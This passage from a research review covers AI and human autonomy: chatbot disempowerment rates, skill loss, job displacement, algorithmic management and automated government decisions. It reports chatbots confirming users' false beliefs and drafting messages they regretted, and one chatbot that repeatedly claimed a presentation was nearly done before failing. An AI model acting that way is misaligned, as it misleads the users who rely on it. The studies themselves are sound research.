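Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

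Opus also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. It detected actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and actual action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). Several people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". Opus detected no actual distortion of value judgments.

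These rates of detected harm are far below the 8% for relationship topics, but the rate for reality distortion is not far below the 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message the next morning has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot, and most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. If a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

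Both potential and detected harm were more common among users who treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it to get through the day, or were in a vulnerable state. About one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability.

To look for change over time, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase continued over months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, users may have had fewer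 technical failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the ratings. It isn't clear from the data which of these happened.

In the same ratings, the conversations that worried the researchers, those with moderate or severe potential, got a larger share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds. So did conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret.

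A company that trained a chatbot only to earn thumbs up might therefore train it to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's training tools would do this. The tool is a preference model, which scores possible answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model favoured. Choosing its favourites neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers very much, so the tool didn't protect people from them.

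### Testing chatbots for support of human agency

Some chatbots may be better than others at leaving people in charge. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 language models 3,000 simulated user requests and scored six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Another language model marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. In one test, a student asked for help understanding a statistical result without being told the explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored ten. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the result outright and scored zero.

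The models' support for users' agency was low to moderate overall, and models that did well on one behaviour often did badly on another. Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the worst for avoiding value manipulation. In the value manipulation tests, a simulated user held a strange value, such as a love of palindromes, and had to choose between it and a conventional one, such as money. A model lost points if it steered the user towards the conventional one.

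These scores measure how models respond to scripted requests, so they can't show whether any real person gained or lost agency. Some of the scoring is also debatable, since an experienced user who asks a vague question may prefer the model's best guess to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues admit this and discourage people from using the scores to rank the models.

### People who feel more capable

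*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, collected participants' diaries, interviewed them, and watched them at home and at work. Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. Koh, whose son is autistic, had known nothing about support services and could now check whether a clinician was worth the fee. Rhonda, a business owner, credited a chatbot with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult.

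People's feeling of agency influenced their use of AI more than the AI's accuracy did. Rhonda's chatbot said it would make her a presentation for investors, repeatedly told her it was nearly finished, and then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because the failure seemed minor compared with everything else it had done for her.

The study is good evidence of why people keep using chatbots, but weaker evidence that they have more power over their lives. It included only daily users, so it left out anyone who had given up on AI. Beacock and colleagues also caution that people who feel more agency may not gain lasting ability. Some participants shared this worry. Travis, who was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb".

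The results can be reconciled with those of Sharma and colleagues. Beacock and colleagues found the largest perceived gains among people with unstable lives, who also used AI for more sensitive matters, while Sharma and colleagues found more distortion among vulnerable people. A classifier given only Rhonda's transcript might well have marked it as a case of handing a moral judgment to AI, though she believes the advice freed her. But a woman whose chatbot has confirmed an imaginary conspiracy may feel just as strongly that she finally sees things clearly. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what was going on in the women's lives, and neither a transcript nor an interview is enough to establish that.

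### Why losing a skill need not disempower

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if a person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values. By that standard, a sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, because he still knows where he is and can go where he wants. Losing the ability to work out what one thinks of one's own marriage, however, would matter a lot.

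This is reasonable for a single situation, which is all their definition covers. But the sailor's satellite receiver may break, and on Oshana's view his autonomy depends partly on whether he could get home without it. People also need some skill to notice when a machine is wrong. A benefits officer who can no longer calculate an irregular income can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, even if the office asks her to approve each one.

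### Doctors working without AI again

To show that disuse weakens a skill, researchers have to measure people who have the skill, let them rely on AI, then take it away and measure them again. The best-known attempt is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

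Nineteen doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed the 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, the range that fits the data reasonably well, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed, as Zhou (2025) notes in a review, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

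The doctors may have found less for reasons other than a loss of skill. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), adds that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors might miss more even if they were as skilled as before.

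A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. However, some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and after adjustment for which doctor did each examination, the group's final rate was about the same as its first.

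Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in the Polish study. A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely to have happened in Norway, but the Norwegian trial could have missed a smaller one. The two trials also used different AI products and measured different outcomes. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Lasting loss of skill among experts is plausible, but so far only one study suggests it.

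### Skills people practise less or never learn

There is better evidence that people do worse immediately after using AI, and that they learn less when AI does the work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with a chatbot and others worked without one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the others, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

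Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. They fixed the flaw in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. In the first experiment, AI users had also skipped more of the final problems, which suggested that they gave up more easily. In the second, that difference was not statistically significant.

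How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. In the fraction experiments, people without a chatbot also got more practice. Those experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't show whether the gap would still be there a week later.

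In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, a collection of ready-made code. Half of them had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. On a later quiz without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the others (0.74 standard deviations), and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the chatbot. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% for the three in which people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking, and from 24% to 39% for the other three. These figures are rough because so few people used the chatbot in each way.

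The programmers had never had this skill, so they could not have lost it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which surveys experiments of this kind, concludes that such experiments alone do not establish lasting skill loss. It also mentions a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it and did no detectable harm to their skill later.

### When individual losses add up

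Bad judgment becomes a collective problem when many people rely on the same AI system, or on systems that make the same mistakes. Society also has a problem when people lose skills and too few can still do the work without AI. Otherwise, millions of people could each accept a few wrong answers or forget a skill without much consequence for society, because their mistakes might cancel out and somebody else might still know how to do the work.

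Many people already share a system. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in late 2025. The effect of a shared error is less certain. Shaw and Nave's chatbot made its mistakes at random, so it did not mislead everybody on the same puzzle, but their results allow a rough calculation. Participants with pay and feedback were right 64% of the time alone, 81% when the chatbot was right and 46% when it was wrong. If a large group of them settled each puzzle by majority vote, they would usually be right without a chatbot but wrong whenever a shared chatbot was wrong, much like the 101 voters with a single adviser. However, the puzzles lead people into the same mistake even without AI. Participants without pay or feedback were right only 42% of the time alone, so their majority would usually have been wrong anyway.

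Skill is different because a society doesn't need everyone to have it. A hospital can cope if only some of its doctors can examine patients well without AI. But skilled people can become scarce even if none of them forgets what they know, as would happen in the housing office if nobody trained successors for the officers who retire. Evidence about learners may therefore matter more in the long run than evidence about experienced doctors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people acquire elite skills, found differences in practice habits between cohorts that were consistent with AI use, but it could not establish that AI caused them.

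The largest study of learners covers ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. It did not change detectably among ten-year-olds, who probably have less access to chatbots. The researchers could not see who was using AI, but in a separate placement test, response times on word problems fell only when students were unsupervised, which is hard to explain if they had simply become quicker at them.

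On supervised tests, the odds that a college student would answer a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, a fall of that size would lower the figure to about 53%. The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. It agrees with an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described by Rismanchian and colleagues, in which about 1,000 students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version of the chatbot designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm.

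On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. A college that looked only at those tests would have concluded that its students were getting better at word problems.

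## Displacement from work and from decisions at work

Most people learn their profession mainly by practising it, so a student who leaves college knowing less mathematics may still catch up if somebody hires her. AI could make that less likely by displacing people at work, which means that they lose a job, a task or a decision-making role to a machine. These losses affect autonomy in different ways, and a person can suffer one without the others.

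Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, have been the standard example of workers AI might replace since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training them because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that ten years later, radiologists are in higher demand than before and in short supply in the United States. The technology has advanced, as Hinton expected. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared, including some that spot possible tumours or measure organs. Radiologists have lost tasks to AI but kept their jobs, which also include checking a scan against the patient's history, deciding how urgent the case is and signing the report.

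A radiologist could also keep her job and most of her tasks but lose discretion, the authority to decide by her own judgment. If her hospital made her write a justification whenever she departed from the AI's reading, she would decide less, even though the employment figures and her job description would stay the same.

If she lost her job, she would lose her income and with it some of the financial independence that Oshana thinks autonomy requires. Losing the task of measuring organs might not take away anything she cares about. Losing discretion would reduce her autonomy at work, though perhaps not in the rest of her life.

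### The task model of automation

Economists who study automation usually analyze tasks rather than whole jobs. Nazareno and Schiff (2021), in *The impact of automation and artificial intelligence on worker well-being*, describe an influential early model of this kind by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. In it, computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and help them in tasks that involve problem-solving or complex communication. The model explained why the computer revolution mostly eliminated middle-skill jobs. AI can now do many tasks that nobody has managed to reduce to explicit rules, so a model for AI should not fix in advance which tasks machines can do.

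Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model that leaves this open. Producing anything requires a range of tasks, and firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, labour's share of income falls, meaning the part of the economy's output that goes to workers as pay. But output also rises because production has become cheaper, and that increases the demand for people in the tasks they still do. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines, which raises labour's share again. What happens to workers' total pay depends on the balance, because

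total pay = labour's share × output.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, spends the same amount on each, and produces output worth 100. People do six of the tasks and machines do four, so workers earn 60 and the owners of the machines earn 40. AI then takes over one of the six human tasks and does it so cheaply that output rises to 130. People now do five tasks, so labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, but total pay rises from 60 to 65 (0.5 × 130).

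Workers as a whole earn about 8% more than before, while the owners' income has grown by more than 60%, from 40 to 65. Workers used to receive one and a half times as much as the owners and now receive the same amount. They are richer but have a smaller share of total income, which could also reduce their political leverage.

The result depends heavily on how much better the machine is. With labour's share at 50%, output has to reach 120 for workers as a whole to avoid a pay cut. If AI did the task only a little more cheaply than people and output rose to 110, total pay would fall to 55. New tasks for people raise labour's share. If one replaced an old machine task, the share would return to 60%, and with output at 130 workers would earn 78.

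Some new tasks have already appeared. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations that include accountants, journalists and software developers. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools said that using them had led to entirely new tasks, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote them. The new tasks included reviewing the quality of AI output and writing rules for AI use. It is too early to tell whether enough new tasks will appear to replace those that people lose.

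Total pay also does not show who receives it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, argue that changing the tasks that make up a job can have large and very uneven effects on earnings. A lawyer who drafts well but handles clients badly could lose a lot of income if AI did the drafting, while a colleague with the opposite strengths might earn more.

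The model is also a limited guide to autonomy because it counts a task as human whenever a firm pays a person to do it. If a benefits officer approves every recommendation her software makes, the software in effect decides, but the model still counts the task as human and her pay as part of labour's share.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that people have already lost jobs to AI is about workers in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It classified occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or speed up the work. After generative AI spread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. This figure is adjusted for events that affected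 whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations stayed stable.

In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they report that by June young people's employment in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

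The 19% figure compares employment in the more exposed occupations with employment in the less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, a 19% gap would mean employment in the exposed ones had fallen from 100 to about 89. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

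Two patterns suggest that AI is a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. Employment of young people also fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is written down in textbooks and procedures and which language models reproduce well. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice.

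But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations began to diverge before AI was widely used. Their estimates are also larger than those from national surveys, so ADP's customers may not be typical.

Rising interest rates are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in hiring. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those dates. Remote work may also have contributed, because beginners learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the declines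 among young workers became notable only in 2024, when AI was much more capable and more firms used it. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline than of the earlier part.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state by how exposed they were to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, but they do not seem to explain why hiring fell so fast in the most exposed industries.

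*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured how exposed each college subject was to AI by looking at the occupations its graduates usually entered. It found that among new graduates of the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into sectors that pay less.

Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a US household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when most new graduates look for work. The graduates' unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included graduates who wanted a job but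 weren't searching for one. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not increase significantly in 2026.

SIEPR found that unemployment among workers of all ages had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests that the job market is weak for young workers generally.

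These findings can be reconciled. Someone who trained as a programmer and took a job in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can stay the same while programming employment and graduates' earnings fall. Fairlie and Wu also looked at graduates as a whole, which would dilute a problem that mainly affected those who had studied the most exposed subjects.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

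Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, so it does not show whether the firms that stopped hiring were using AI. In Denmark, researchers can link surveys of AI use to tax records of everyone's earnings and hours. Two groups of researchers who used such records to compare AI users with non-users reached different results.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for the decline.

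In September 2026, economists at Denmark's central bank found that adopting AI clearly reduced firms' employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that reported no AI use, measuring each firm's employment against its trend from 2021 and 2022. Relative to the non-users, employment at the adopters was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. In occupations exposed to AI, it was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change, and the adopters shrank by hiring less. The number of employees who had been there less than two years fell by about a quarter relative to trend.

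The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where total employment ended up about 15% below trend. Large adopters moved people out of exposed occupations but kept total employment on trend.

The later data explain only part of the disagreement. The gap nearly doubled during 2025, but the 6% gap after two years was already larger than Humlum and Vestergaard's results seem to allow. The groups that each team compared may matter more. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work even in workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots. Their workplace comparison was partly between more and less AI use, which would make any effect harder to detect. Bonin and colleagues compared early adopters with firms that reported no AI use, but early adopters may differ in other ways. A manager who plans to shrink the company might buy AI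 for that reason, so Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline.

The results are also mixed outside Denmark. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 analysis of France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms, and fewer contracts were ending.

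In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), Chandar and Klein Teeselink examined 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They treated a company as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI. At adopters' foreign affiliates, the junior share of the workforce fell relative to similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because the number of senior employees grew. Total employment at these affiliates may have grown slightly. So a falling junior share doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs for juniors.

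Researchers who compare occupations more and less exposed to AI can wrongly attribute to AI the effects of anything else that affected the exposed ones, such as higher interest rates. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't avoids much of this problem, but it misses effects that spread beyond the adopters. For example, a firm without AI might stop hiring junior accountants because it expects to buy the software next year, or because it sends the work to a company that already has it. Researchers using this method would not attribute those lost jobs to AI.

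### How many jobs AI has cost so far

None of these researchers found that AI had caused mass unemployment. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the link between an industry's exposure and its falling employment to firms adopting AI. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, inferred that people the adopting firms might have hired had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). In the United States, a Yale Budget Lab analysis dated 14 October found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

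Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* goes further and calls claims that AI is harming particular groups of workers premature. Its caution seems right about how much of the harm AI has caused, but somewhat excessive about whether young workers have a problem. Payroll records, US government data and French data all show that firms have become less willing to hire young people into occupations exposed to AI, though how much of this is due to AI is still disputed. Most of the data describe firms that adopted AI when it was considerably less capable than it is now, so the data are a weak basis for predicting the next few years.

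If displacement happens mainly through reduced hiring, the people it harms have little power to resist it. Employees who face dismissal can negotiate, strike or go to court. A graduate who would have been hired if not for AI doesn't know that AI is the reason she wasn't, and she has no employer to complain to. Reduced hiring may also leave firms with fewer people to promote later, since they normally choose their senior decision-makers from people who started as juniors.

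AI may also widen some people's options. Humlum and Vestergaard found that people who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work, which require no formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. People who switch may be unusually ambitious, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. But if chatbots help people enter occupations that used to be closed to them, those people have gained some of the real options that autonomy in Oshana's sense depends on.

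### Robots and control over one's work

Employment records can't show whether people who keep their jobs still control how they do them. Researchers have studied this for longer with industrial robots than with AI. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined worker surveys from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on robots per 10,000 workers in 14 industries across 20 European countries. The surveys recorded how much autonomy workers felt they had over their tasks and how meaningful they found their work.

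Nikolova and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of robots per worker reduces autonomy by 1% and meaningfulness by 0.9%. Industries that adopt robots quickly may differ from others in other respects, so the researchers used instrumental variables to isolate the effect of the robots. This method relies only on the part of the change in robot adoption that comes from an outside influence.

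These effects are small, but robot numbers have often much more than doubled. The average increase between 2005 and 2020 was 389%, which at the same rate would correspond to about a 4% loss of autonomy. If the food and drink industry, which employs nearly 4.5 million people in these countries, acquired as many robots per worker as the car industry, autonomy would fall by an estimated 7.5% and meaningfulness by 6.8%.

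The loss of autonomy occurs entirely among workers who do repetitive tasks. It disappears for people who work with computers, and Nikolova and colleagues interpret such work as being in control of the machine. Dealing with other people at work also helps workers keep a sense of autonomy. The loss of meaning, however, occurs more or less regardless of a worker's tasks or education.

Robots can affect workers even without replacing them. Yam, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, found in several studies that exposure to robots made people feel less secure in their jobs, including in industries that robots did not threaten. They ran an experiment in Singapore, followed engineers in India who worked with robots, and compared 185 American metropolitan areas. The metropolitan comparison used online searches for recruitment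 sites to measure insecurity, which is crude because people also search when they want a better job. Among the engineers, insecurity was associated with burnout and rudeness to colleagues. In an online experiment, writing about their own values seemed to ease people's insecurity somewhat, though it would not make their jobs safer.

Industrial robots are an imperfect guide to AI that makes decisions. A robot that welds or packs takes over physical work and may set the pace for the people beside it, but it doesn't judge whether an applicant deserves an interview. Yam and colleagues excluded algorithms without a physical body because they expected people to find these less threatening, but they formed that expectation before ChatGPT. The groups at risk may also differ. Robots reduced autonomy mostly for people with repetitive tasks and little education, whereas AI can take over judgments that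 professionals make. The finding that working at a computer protected people's autonomy may not carry over to AI either, because it applied when people controlled the machine. A benefits officer who is shown a decision to approve also works at a computer, but may have little control over the decision.

### Management by algorithm

AI can also take over decisions from a worker's boss. In algorithmic management, software does what a manager would otherwise do, such as assigning work, setting its pace, rating people or dismissing them. The best-known example is ride-hailing apps, which choose the driver for each trip and can block drivers after poor ratings.

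Suppose the warehouse worker from the housing case used to get her shifts from a supervisor. Software now predicts next week's orders, draws up the rota and sets how many parcels each person must pack in an hour. She has lost some control over her pace. Her supervisor has lost discretion too, and that may hurt her more. She could once ask him for Thursday off to take her son to the dentist, but now he can't change the rota. If the software only proposed a rota that the supervisor could change, both of them might be better off than before.

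Some workers would prefer the software even if it decided alone, because a supervisor can reward his friends and punish people who complain, and he can't do that when a program applies the same rules to everyone. On the republican theory, however, the worker still has a master if the company can change the rules whenever it likes. Power over her has moved from a supervisor she could talk to, who controlled perhaps thirty people, to whoever configures the software for every warehouse the company owns.

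Nazareno and Schiff distinguish several ways automation could affect workers who keep their jobs, including changes in how much freedom they have at work and how they are monitored. A packer may be allowed to arrange her work as she likes and still be monitored. If software records her every pause, she will probably arrange her work around what it records.

Researchers matched a measure of how easily computers could take over each of 402 occupations with American survey data from 2002 to 2018. Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation reported less stress but worse health, and were equally or slightly less satisfied with their jobs. The lower stress may come from making fewer decisions, but the data can't confirm this. The measure is a forecast of what computers could do, so it doesn't show which workers were managed by software, and the survey data predate generative AI.

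A better test would follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced such software, and would record who chose it. Many of the Danish workers who used chatbots without their employer's encouragement had delegated tasks by choice, which a packer with an hourly target has not done. Even the Danish workers' choice had limits, as 85% of the chatbot users in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey spent the time they saved on other tasks for the same employer.

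## When governments delegate decisions to automated systems

A benefit claimant who dislikes an automated decision has no other state to apply to, whereas a packer who dislikes the software that sets her targets can look for another employer, although she may not find one. The state can also tax the claimant, fine her or send debt collectors. Delegation by governments affects collective autonomy too, because officials act in the voters' name and under laws that the voters' representatives have passed.

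### Voters, officials and software

Economists and political scientists study delegation with principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. The agent usually knows more about the task and may want something different, and the principal can't watch the agent all the time. A car owner, for example, can't easily tell whether a mechanic replaced her brake pads. Principals protect themselves by inspecting the work, paying for good results and dismissing bad agents.

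A democratic government is a chain of delegation. Voters elect representatives, who pass a law on housing benefit and leave a minister to carry it out. The minister relies on senior officials, and they rely on the officer who reads claimants' payslips. An office that buys software to judge the claims adds another agent to the end of the chain, and often a private supplier as well.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the theory to this last link. An AI system's decisions can differ from what the office wanted because its training data were biased or somebody specified its goal badly, even though it has no career to advance and doesn't get lazy. Some of the usual remedies, such as warning a careless officer, don't work on a program. A manager can have it corrected or replaced, provided that somebody notices the fault and the office has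 an alternative. The theory also normally assumes that the principal sets the terms, whereas a government often has to take what suppliers offer.

Wuttke and colleagues identify three weak points in delegation to AI:

- Assessability is whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. It is low if the benefits officer sees only the word "refuse".
- Dependency is the difficulty of reversing the delegation. It grows as the office dismisses the people who used to do the work.
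- Contestability is the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed. It is low if an appeal takes two years, or if the same system hears it.

An office can have any one of these problems without the others. A simple published formula is easy to assess, but claimants may have no way to contest the result. An office can easily abandon a model that nobody understands while the staff who used to make the decisions still work there.

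Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success". The system works well at first, so the government uses it more widely and cuts staff, and the loss of control becomes obvious only when it is hard to undo. Better systems could make this worse, because those who delegate have the most trouble supervising an agent far more competent than they are.

### A British experiment on trust and control

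To find out how citizens might react, Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail (the release of defendants before trial), with one description for each task. The researchers randomly chose which of five versions of each description a person saw. In one version, people did the work, with delays or inconsistent decisions. In another, AI took over some or all of the work and the text included only benefits, such as welfare decisions within days instead of four to six weeks. The other three listed the same benefits and added a paragraph about a problem with dependency, contestability or assessability.

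After each description, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7. Two were about trusting the government, and two were about losing control, including "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
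| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description of AI made people trust the government more but also feel less in control. When the text stressed dependency, the share of answers above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale rose from 45% to 82%. After reading about any one of the three problems, about two-thirds of participants or slightly more wanted the state to use less AI.

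However, participants were reacting to descriptions, some of which the researchers had written to highlight risks. The welfare text on dependency said that the agency could no longer replace the officials it had dismissed and was "at the mercy of the AI system". Few people would report feeling in control after reading that. The large effects therefore show that people mind losing control when told they have lost it, but not how often government AI causes this loss or how people feel after years of dealing with it.

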